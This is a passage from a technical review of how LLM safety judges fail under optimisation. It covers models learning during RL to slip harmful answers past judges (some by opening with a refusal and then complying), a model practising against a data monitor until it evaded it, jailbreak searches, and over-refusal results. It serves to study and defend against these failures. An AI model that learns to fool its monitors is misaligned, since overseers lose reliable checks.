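Reassuring phrases sway many judges but rarely changed Jev's verdicts. Adding an opinion, a claim of authority or a claim of safety to harmful responses flipped at most 1.7% of its verdicts and none of its confident ones. Jev's question includes an instruction to ignore any safety claims in the response, which probably helps.

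### Concentration and escape

Lee and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. For other prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal. Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also scored the responses, but their scores were not used in training.

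In this study, passed harm is the share of all responses to harmful prompts that a reference judge labels harmful but the training judge confidently marks safe. If passed harm shrinks but makes up a growing share of the remaining harm, Lee and colleagues call this concentration. If passed harm grows, they call it escape, because the model is shifting toward harmful content that the training judge doesn't detect.

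The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299 for six of the Llama runs. Qwen3Guard is the reference judge except in the last column.

| Reward | All harmful responses | Passed harm | Passed share of all harm | Passed harm, according to gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
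| Jev's yes/no verdict, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Jev's yes/no verdict, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 3% → 55% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 2% → 33% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

Lee and colleagues did 11 runs with Jev's probability as the reward, across both models and several training settings. Passed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven by statistical test, but its share of the remaining harm usually rose. In the second run in the table, for example, total harm fell by about 70% and passed harm by only 25%. The model was producing less of both the harm Jev passed and the harm it caught, but a developer who tracked only the share would have concluded that the model was learning to evade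 Jev.

Turning Jev's probability into a yes/no verdict at 0.5 changed the outcome. Passed harm rose by 1.5 points in one run and 1.7 in the other, which meets the definition of escape. A standard test would not have revealed this, because the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5% in both runs.

Lee and colleagues note that 92% of the groups of responses to harmful prompts had eight identical scores under the yes/no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. They also note that scores in the remaining groups varied much more under the yes/no reward, with a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 0.06. The larger spread should hardly matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

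The identical scores may matter a great deal, though. Suppose a group contains seven refusals that score 0.99 and one harmful response that Jev fails to flag but scores slightly lower, at 0.94. A probability reward strongly discourages the harmful response. A yes/no reward gives all eight responses a 1, so it doesn't discourage the harmful one at all. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation or try rewards with a few intermediate grades.

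The evidence for escape under Jev's yes/no reward comes from two runs on one model. When Lee and colleagues split the prompts by subject, the rise in passed harm was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, about a tenth of the harmful ones. It was 5.2 and 6.7 points there, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on the rest. Under the other reference judge, gpt-oss, the change on the health prompts was not significant. When GPT-4o mini gave the yes/no verdicts instead of Jev, passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant.

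### Harm behind a refusal

In the runs with WildGuard as the judge, Qwen3Guard marked well under 1% of responses as harmful by the end. But by gpt-oss's labels, passed harm rose in both runs, significantly in the first, where it doubled. Most of the responses behind that rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard marked only 18 of 310 such responses from late in training as unsafe.

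Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording can mislead both judges. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that a model can find this weakness through training, without anyone designing the attack. It also shows how a reference judge can fail as an independent check if it shares the training judge's weakness.

Benchmark results were mixed. In the two runs, HarmBench attack success fell to 4.0% and 6.3%, but scores on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful answers, rose from the original model's 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031. No human checked the responses from the WildGuard runs, so the estimated size of the problem depends on gpt-oss's judgments being right.

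### What people made of the passed responses

For the fourth stage, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, had marked unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% of these were harmful according to the final human labels. The rate was 11.1% among the 18 that Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe, the category used for the main measurements. Counting harmful passes by Qwen3Guard's labels therefore gave a total seven to nine times too high.

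The human labels are also uncertain. The annotators' agreement was only 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they disagreed, one annotator's label was final. Of the 60 responses, 33.3% were called harmful by at least one annotator, but the annotators didn't agree on any confident miss. Many of Jev's misses seem to be cases where people disagree about what counts as harm.

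Overstating harm by a constant factor wouldn't change the direction of the trends, but the audit covered only the end of training, so it can't show whether the factor was constant. The audit also left out the yes/no runs, so the rise in those runs could be real harm or borderline answers that Qwen3Guard tends to flag.

Stronger judges did little better on the disputed cases. Ten confidently passed responses were harmful according to the final labels. GPT-4o mini, which judged uncertain cases in some runs, caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one, the same one for both.

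### Refusals and shorter answers

Jev's reward on harmless prompts penalised refusals, but this did not reliably prevent over-refusal. Lee and colleagues tested the models on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful. With Jev's probability as the reward, Llama's refusal rate fell from 28.7% to 25.6% in one run and 15.7% in the other. Qwen's rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%.

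Llama's answers to ordinary requests deteriorated in a different way. Their average length fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283, and a judge preferred them to the original model's answers in only 23% and 34% of comparisons. The reward penalised refusals but not thin answers. A rewriter could deteriorate similarly if short, vague text can pass its meaning check.

Adding a helpfulness score from Jev raised Llama's win rate to 59% and 53%, and HarmBench attack success ended at 1.7% and 3.3%. Passed harm still fell, but over-refusal remained a problem, at 42.8% and 22.9% for Llama and 70.2% and 26.6% for Qwen.

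Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini during training made Llama more cautious, with refusal rates of 49.7% and 39.3%, but did not clearly improve safety. In the human audit, GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses that Jev was uncertain about, but it also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. A model trained on such verdicts also learns to avoid harmless answers.

Results could also change sharply within a run. In one Llama run, GPT-4o mini judged every response to a harmful prompt, and HarmBench attack success fell from 73.0% after 100 steps to 1.7% after 200. A developer who tests only one saved version of a model could therefore misjudge the reward.

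### Do better judges withstand more training?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared judges of different quality under the same training. Small Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. An LLM judge that didn't have the correct answers estimated whether each solution was right, and GRPO used this estimate as the reward, without a KL penalty.

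A wrong answer that the judge accepts is the equivalent of a miss. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and F the share it accepts later, Wang measures the depth of hacking as

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

It is 0 if training hasn't made wrong answers any more convincing and 1 if the judge accepts them all. The table shows results for the smaller of two models, which has 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of the test problems before this training.

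| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted | Depth of hacking | Problems solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
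| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |

Judges that ranked answers better before training were generally hacked less. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a wide uncertainty range of −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger judge did better. Across families, size predicted results poorly, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

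Even the best judge accepted nearly half of all wrong answers by the end of training. Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge scored this solution 0.82.

No model trained on a judge's scores improved by more than four percentage points on average. To check whether the judges were the cause, Wang trained both models again with a reward for correct answers. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then solved 5.4 percentage points more problems, so the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward, so its lack of improvement under the best judge isn't evidence of hacking, though its collapse to 9% and 2% under the weakest judges is.

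Another theory is that a model takes longer to hack its judge the more capable the judge is relative to the model. Wang compared two pairs of model-judge combinations chosen in advance and found the opposite in both, with the model at the larger disadvantage fooling its judge sooner. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of this gap from the effect of the judge's own quality.

Safety training may be less prone to this problem. Wang's models couldn't easily get more sums right, so the quickest way to raise their scores was to make convincing mistakes. A model can refuse a harmful request, which is safe and earns a high score. That could explain why passed harm fell in every run that used Jev's probability, while the acceptance of wrong answers rose in all 12 of Wang's combinations. A rewriter that loses reward for refusing or dropping content has fewer ways to score well without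 fooling the judge, so its incentives may be closer to those of Wang's models.

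## What automated attack searches reveal about judge errors

Researchers often automate the search for jailbreaks. Their software generates a prompt, sends it to the model under attack, has a judge score the reply, and keeps whatever the judge labels harmful. A safety rewriter runs the same loop but keeps whatever the judge labels safe, so the two loops collect opposite errors. The rewriter collects misses, which are harmful texts labeled safe, while the attack search collects false alarms, which are harmless replies counted as successful attacks.

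Suppose a judge correctly flags 0.1% of a model's replies to a request as harmful and wrongly flags another 0.4% that are harmless. An attack that makes up to 1,000 independent attempts, stopping at the first flagged reply, will appear to succeed on 99.3% of requests. Only one in five flagged replies is harmful, so the true success rate is 19.9%. If the model never gave a harmful reply, false alarms alone would produce an apparent success rate of 98.2%. The same arithmetic applies to a system that retries until a rewrite passes, except that the errors are missed harms instead of false alarms.

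Some attacks try to get past the judge, so they collect examples of what it misses. In a test described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude practised against a monitor for training data until it could write data that passed the monitor and still taught a small model to misbehave. Searches that use a judge only to count successes reveal less about what it misses, but researchers have checked thousands of those results by hand, which shows how a search affects a judge's apparent accuracy.

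### How the judge enters the search

The simplest attack, sampling, sends many slightly varied copies of a request and keeps the reply that the judge rates most harmful. This is best-of-n with the sign reversed, and the judge affects only which reply is kept. In iterative refinement, a second language model reads each reply, often with the judge's verdict, and rewrites the request. The judge influences the search most directly when its score is part of what an optimiser maximises, as in the reinforcement learning experiments on safety judges.

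Prompt optimisers can also serve as attack tools. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used one to raise the average danger score of Qwen3 8B's replies from 0.09 to 0.79. However, the optimiser was maximising scores from the same judge that measured this rise, and they checked only 25 scored replies by hand.

### Empty jailbreaks

Inflated success rates are an old problem in jailbreak research. Many early papers reported that their jailbreaks worked nearly every time. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that in many of these cases, the model had stopped refusing but gave no useful answer. For example, one paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 just by translating requests into a less common language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were generally vacuous or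 incoherent.

They had five people score 1,361 replies from four models and compared the median human score with the scores of nine automatic graders, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple search for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average. It even ranked the attack methods in roughly the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39. Four LLM judges from other work overrated the replies by 0.15 to 0.35. Souly and colleagues' own grader uses the formula

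score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that neither refuses nor helps therefore scores 0. This grader overrated the replies by only 0.01. A smaller model that they trained to imitate it underrated them by 0.02.

Even a grader with almost no average error can inflate the results of a search that keeps only its highest scores. Souly and colleagues ran 37 attack methods on three models. No single method averaged more than 0.74 on any model, but choosing the best-scoring method for each request gave averages of 0.95 to 0.99. They took this as a sign that leading models were still highly vulnerable. Part of the rise is probably real, since different methods may work on different requests. But some of it is probably the winner's curse, because picking the highest score favors replies that the grader overrated.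 The human scores don't directly show how much, because they came from a different set of replies.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. They tested the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers in both tests.

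Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get round the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. If B is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, and J is the share of correct answers among those a jailbreak obtains, then

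jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. Only about 8% of the answers obtained by PAIR, an iterative refinement attack, were correct, a relative drop in accuracy of 91%. Some other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell.

Part of PAIR's tax may come from rewording that omits information needed for the right answer. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also tested a version instructed to change only the context and leave the question alone. A safety rewriter can lose meaning in the same way, and a judge that checks only for refusal would not detect the loss in either case.

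This loss of ability offers less protection when the jailbroken model is stronger. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost only 7.7%.

### What people made of the flagged replies

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the largest human check of such attacks discussed here. The attacks used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench against four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The five methods were plain requests sent repeatedly, best-of-n with up to 10,000 attempts per request, PAIR, and two versions of an optimiser called GCG. The original GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, while GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's score to guide the search.

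The small grader from Souly and colleagues scored every reply, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5. They rated the model's compliance from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. They didn't judge whether the information was correct, so harmful instructions that wouldn't work still counted.

The research team labelled 2,370 replies and paid annotators labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The abstract gives this total, but the paper's list of contributions gives 6,442, evidently by mistake. The 1,437 harmful replies are 22% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones are 78%, but the paper swaps these percentages. Nearly four in five of the replies that the grader had flagged were harmless, so the labelled set is far from "relatively balanced", as the paper describes it.

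Four other judges then labelled a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges did little better, with three of them scoring 51%, 54% and 59% overall. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

Changing the judges' thresholds would not have solved the problem. For Llama's replies, the AUC of the judge JailJudge ranged from 0.48 under the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 0.64 under the original GCG, and 0.5 is no better than chance. This could mean that optimising against a judge produces replies that are harder to judge. But these are the extremes among several attacks, for one judge and one model, so chance may explain part of the gap.

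### Why the judges did so badly

The paper concludes that judges perform close to chance in adversarial settings, and attributes this to differences between attack outputs and the texts developers use to validate judges. But the way it selected replies may explain much of the result. In an invented example, an attack produces 10,000 replies, 200 of them harmful. A first judge flags 150 harmful replies and 550 harmless ones, so 21% of its flags are right, about the same as in the study. The table shows how a second judge performs on all the replies and on those the first judge flagged.

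| | All 10,000 replies | The 700 flagged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 150 of 200 (75%) | 130 of 150 (87%) |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 490 of 9,800 (5%) | 385 of 550 (70%) |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of each | 85% | 58% |

The second judge's accuracy drops from 85% to 58% because it raises most of its false alarms on the same replies as the first judge, and because the selection leaves out thousands of refusals that both judges label correctly. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would stay at 85%.

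Real judges share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the three judges with accuracies of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. The near-chance figure is therefore a poor estimate of how judges perform on everything an attack produces, but it is more informative about the replies that an attack study would count as successes. In the example, using the second judge to confirm the first one's flags would raise the share of correct flags only from 21% to 25%.

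A simpler possible cause of the high share of false alarms among the grader's flags is that harmful replies are rare in a long search, which lowers precision. If one reply in 200 is harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones is right about only 18% of its flags. A grader that did well in the tests by Souly and colleagues could therefore do badly after a search with thousands of attempts, even if the replies were no harder to judge.

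The research team labelled only flagged replies because most of the others were plain refusals, and checking them would have used up the budget. The study therefore doesn't measure how many harmful replies the first grader missed, which would have been the most useful number for a safety rewriter.

### Correcting a success rate for precision

An attack's success rate is usually the share of requests for which the judge flags at least one reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects this figure by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also labelled harmful. In one comparison, best-of-n had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Invented figures show how an order can reverse:

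| Attack | Reported success | Precision | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Refinement | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The correction assumes that the attacker gets one flagged reply per request. If sampling produced five flagged replies, each with an independent 20% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful for 67% of the requests with flagged replies. The corrected success rate would then be 64%, not 19%. Only an attacker who can recognise a useful answer without the judge benefits from the extra replies. Best-of-n's fall to last place therefore shows that a single flag is weak evidence of harm when the reply comes from best-of-n, but it doesn't show that best-of-n is the least dangerous attack.

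The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting the attack as successful. This helps less when the judge's errors depend on the request. If a judge always flags a certain kind of harmless reply as harmful, five such replies are no better evidence than one.

Precision has two other weaknesses as a correction. It ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, and it changes with the share of harmful replies, so a figure from one set of replies may be wrong for another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening that avoids both. If p is the share of replies that the judge flags, then

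estimated share harmful = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that the judge passes.

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a precision of 90/110, or 82%, on a labelled set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. If a researcher uses it on a model that gives harmful replies 20% of the time, it flags 34% of all replies (18% harmful and 16% harmless). Multiplying 34% by the 82% precision gives an estimated harmful-reply rate of 28%, which is too high. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity gives the correct rate, (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20.

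Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the formula on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies. An LLM judge's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models, and the formula reduced the bias for each one. The results were still imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled set and the new one. The large differences between attacks and models in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that they often aren't. The formula also becomes very unstable when the judge is close to chance. If a judge is right about 57% of replies in a balanced set, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.14, so the formula divides by 0.14, and an error of one percentage point in p changes the estimate by about seven points. A study that labels only flagged replies can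 measure the flagging judge's precision, but not its sensitivity or specificity.

### Longer searches and unanimous judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear relation between how far an attack had progressed and how harmful people rated its flagged replies. The paper suggests that the attacks may be exploiting quirks of the judge instead of producing more harmful replies. But if the attacks were getting better at this, the judges' scores should have risen as the attacks progressed, and they didn't consistently do so.

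How the replies were selected probably matters here too. Jailbreaks may work mainly by getting the model to stop refusing, and the first grader had already removed most refusals. A longer search could still produce more flagged replies without making each one more harmful. The paper's appendix offers a similar explanation.

The research team also checked whether agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. For each reply, they calculated

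1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

and p is the share of judges that call the reply harmful. The result is 1 when four judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous on average but usually wrong. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

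One proposed remedy is to test attacks only on requests that judges label accurately. Keeping the 41 requests with the highest accuracy raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% (53% in a figure caption) to 70%. Some of this gain comes from using the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy, so it may shrink on new replies. The smaller set also leaves out the kinds of harm that judges recognise least reliably, which a rewriter could most easily let through.

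### When the attack changes the meaning

A safety rewriter is more like an attack that tries to change a classifier's verdict on a given text than one that searches for harmful replies. Researchers studied the first kind of attack on ordinary text classifiers years before guard models became common. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two examples, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the verdict changes. The classifiers mostly judged whether reviews were positive or negative.

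Many of the successful attacks changed what the review said. In one, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's verdict went from positive to negative. This counted as a successful TextFooler attack, though many readers would agree with the new verdict. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 meant "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". The average ratings were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack.

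They then used human ratings to raise TextFooler's minimum embedding similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and they added a grammar checker. The average meaning rating rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing only the word-similarity rule raised the success rate to 53–87%.

The lower figures probably understate how easily a rewording can fool these classifiers, because such strict rules also reject good paraphrases. Both attacks also swap only single words, while a safety rewriter can recast a whole sentence. Still, much of the attacks' original success came from a loose definition of "same meaning". Compared with the stricter rules, the similarity threshold of 0.70 that every rewrite in El-Haj's study passed looks very low, although scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable.

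A safety rewriter is often supposed to change a text's meaning, so researchers will overstate how often it fools judges if they count every changed verdict as a judge's error, and overstate how safe it is if they count them all as successes.

Loose rules can also make one search method look better than another. TextFooler reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same rules on a set of film reviews, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often: 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from accepting worse synonyms. A developer who compared two safety rewriters only by how often their rewrites pass could be misled in the same way if the rewriters used different meaning checks.

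## How to detect and limit fitting to the judge

The training judge's score can rise because the rewriter is making text safer, letting harmful content through or deleting content. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence from outside the optimisation loop. A second automatic judge is the cheapest source and can catch errors that only the training judge makes. Detecting errors that both judges make requires fixed rules, new labels or human readers.

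### Held-out judges and frozen test sets

A held-out judge scores the rewriter's output but never influences it. The developer uses this judge and the one used for optimisation to score output from the same test prompts, before and after optimisation. The developer then compares the relative changes, because some judges flag far more than others. The image-prompt rewriter POSI reduced both measures by about half. Three rounds of the method by Jeon and colleagues cut the share of images flagged by Q16 or NudeNet by 73%, but the share flagged by the held-out judge MHSC by only 56%. The wider gap suggests that some of the extra improvement was specific to Q16, which had supplied the reward.

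A frozen test set is a set of prompts that the developer puts aside before optimisation begins. Splitting the prompts by topic, as Lumer and colleagues did, keeps near-copies of the training prompts out of the test set. In their three runs, the validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.034 to 0.160, so the gap from a single run is a poor measure of overfitting.

They also checked their held-out judge, Claude Opus 4.8, against one author's labels for 45 citations. It agreed with the author on 91% of relevance decisions, compared with 78% for the judge used in the reward. Without a check like this, a developer can't tell which judge is wrong when the two disagree.

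If correct answers are available, researchers can measure fitting directly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines reward hacking as the judge's verdicts becoming less correlated with the correct answers during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracks specific patterns. For each one, it measures how often an output shows the pattern, is wrong and still passes the judge, then subtracts the rate before training so that the judge's original errors don't count as hacking.

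One of its control experiments used a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box. The model began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which had not been seeded with the pattern, produced it only five times in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it. If a test finds no exploitation, the rewriter may just not have found the loophole yet.

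More fundamentally, agreement between judges is weak evidence because their scores alone can't separate a text's true quality from an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Leaving aside constant offsets, each judge's score is the text's true quality plus that judge's error. If the quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Five judges that give a rewrite a safety score of 0.9 may all be right about a safe text or all wrong about a harmful one.

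The choice of held-out judge can also affect the result. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that the judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Using two held-out judges at least reveals such conflicts. In the WildGuard training runs by Lee and colleagues, only one of the two reference judges detected the rise in passed harm.

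### Judge panels and reward ensembles

Combining judges that make different mistakes should make each mistake harder to exploit. According to Afrin and Shihab's review, Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles of reward models often reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles work better when their members differ before fine-tuning on preferences, but that all members miss some of the same failures.

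The benefit depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average score is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence entailed, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

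The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is useful evidence but far from proof. Weighting the votes differently closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

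Kohli's judges rated fixed texts, whereas Afrin and Shihab tested panels under optimisation, using up to five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The full panel chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about three percentage points more than single judges did on average. It also overrated its choices less than single judges did. But the published figures imply that about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so the panel usually missed a correct answer when there was one. Five other ways of using the judges' scores, such as taking the lowest, did not clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

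More searching can cancel out what a panel gains. Afrin and Shihab show that, for errors without heavy tails, the average overstatement of a selected answer is at most

√(2 · v · log K),

where v is the variance of the panel's average error and K is the number of candidates. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 have 60% of a single judge's variance. By this formula, raising K from 10 to about 46 brings the limit back to where it was with one judge.

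Running the same judge several times helps even less, because its systematic errors recur each time. When Lumer and colleagues scored everything three times during optimisation, results varied less between runs, but the gain on unseen topics was smaller (0.059, compared with 0.075 for single scoring).

A safety system can also require every judge to pass a rewrite before releasing it. In the offline test by Lee and colleagues, requiring Llama Guard 3 to agree would have caught half of Jev's 30 confident misses. This rule also causes more false alarms, because any one judge can block a harmless text.

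### Limits on optimisation

A developer can also stop the search before it reaches the judge's worst errors. A KL penalty is meant to do this during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a weak penalty throughout their experiments. In the first round of training, true quality still fell below zero on their scale once the KL divergence passed about 200. A stronger penalty would have stopped the model sooner, but it would also have penalized useful and harmful changes of the same size equally.

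Prompt optimisers often limit the number of edits or the prompt's length instead, but Wahi points out that this restricts the text and not the behaviour it produces.

Drawing fewer candidates in best-of-n sampling reduces harm if the harmful rewrites that the judge misses score highest, but it can increase both harm and refusals if safe rewrites score highest. A developer has to know which kind scores highest before choosing n.

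Khalaf and colleagues offer a method called HedgeTune for making this choice. It needs a sample of outputs with both the judge's scores and trustworthy quality labels. Let u be an output's position in the judge's ranking, from 0 to 1, and q(u) the average true quality at that position. The expected quality of best-of-n is

Q(n) = ∫ q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune looks for the n at which Q stops rising, where

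∫ q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

In the earlier worked example where misses score highest, misses fill the top 2% of the ranking and safe rewrites fill the next 20%. If a safe rewrite counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the equation gives n = 11, the value at which the largest share of users receive a safe rewrite.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer kind of selection, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very high λ it is ordinary best-of-n. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about 50 candidates upward, true quality was about 10% higher with a tuned λ than with best-of-n.

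HedgeTune most needs labels for the highest-ranked rewrites, but random samples contain few of them. A random sample of 1,000 rewrites contains, on average, one from the top 0.1% of the ranking, yet the highest-ranked of 1,000 candidates comes from that group 63% of the time. HedgeTune also assumes that quality has a single turning point as the number of candidates grows, which isn't always true. It needs new labels whenever the judge or rewriter changes.

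The first rewrite that passes may score just below the threshold, so stopping there also has a drawback. The developer has to weigh these uncertain passes against the risk that a longer search finds unsafe rewrites that the judge confidently passes.

Developers can also limit what the rewriter learns from each rejection. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied guards that block an AI agent's unsafe actions while an attacker reads the guard's messages. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guard gave no explanation and 39.3% when it followed handwritten rules for explaining rejections. A set of learned rules kept the rate at 31.1% and helped users complete more legitimate tasks. A safety rewriter usually has no malicious goal, but detailed feedback could help it find the judge's gaps in the same way. Withholding feedback can also cause problems, since Lumer and colleagues found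 that prompts optimised with only a single number as feedback did worse on unseen topics.

### Meaning checks as hard constraints

A system can treat the meaning check as a hard constraint and reject every rewrite that fails it, however safe the rewrite looks.

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) shows why the constraint is needed, using a rewriter trained to attack models. When the only reward was success according to a safety evaluator, the rewriter's score kept rising, but its prompts stopped preserving the intent of the original requests. It had learned to exploit the evaluator without making the attacks work.

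But a rewriter can also learn to satisfy the meaning check, and retries make this easier. D-Judge's entailment check accepted 24% of the rewrites that had changed the original's information. If a rewriter produced only such rewrites and the check's errors were independent, at least one of five attempts would be accepted 75% of the time (1 − 0.76⁵). Training the rewriter on the check's verdicts could also raise the 24% acceptance rate.

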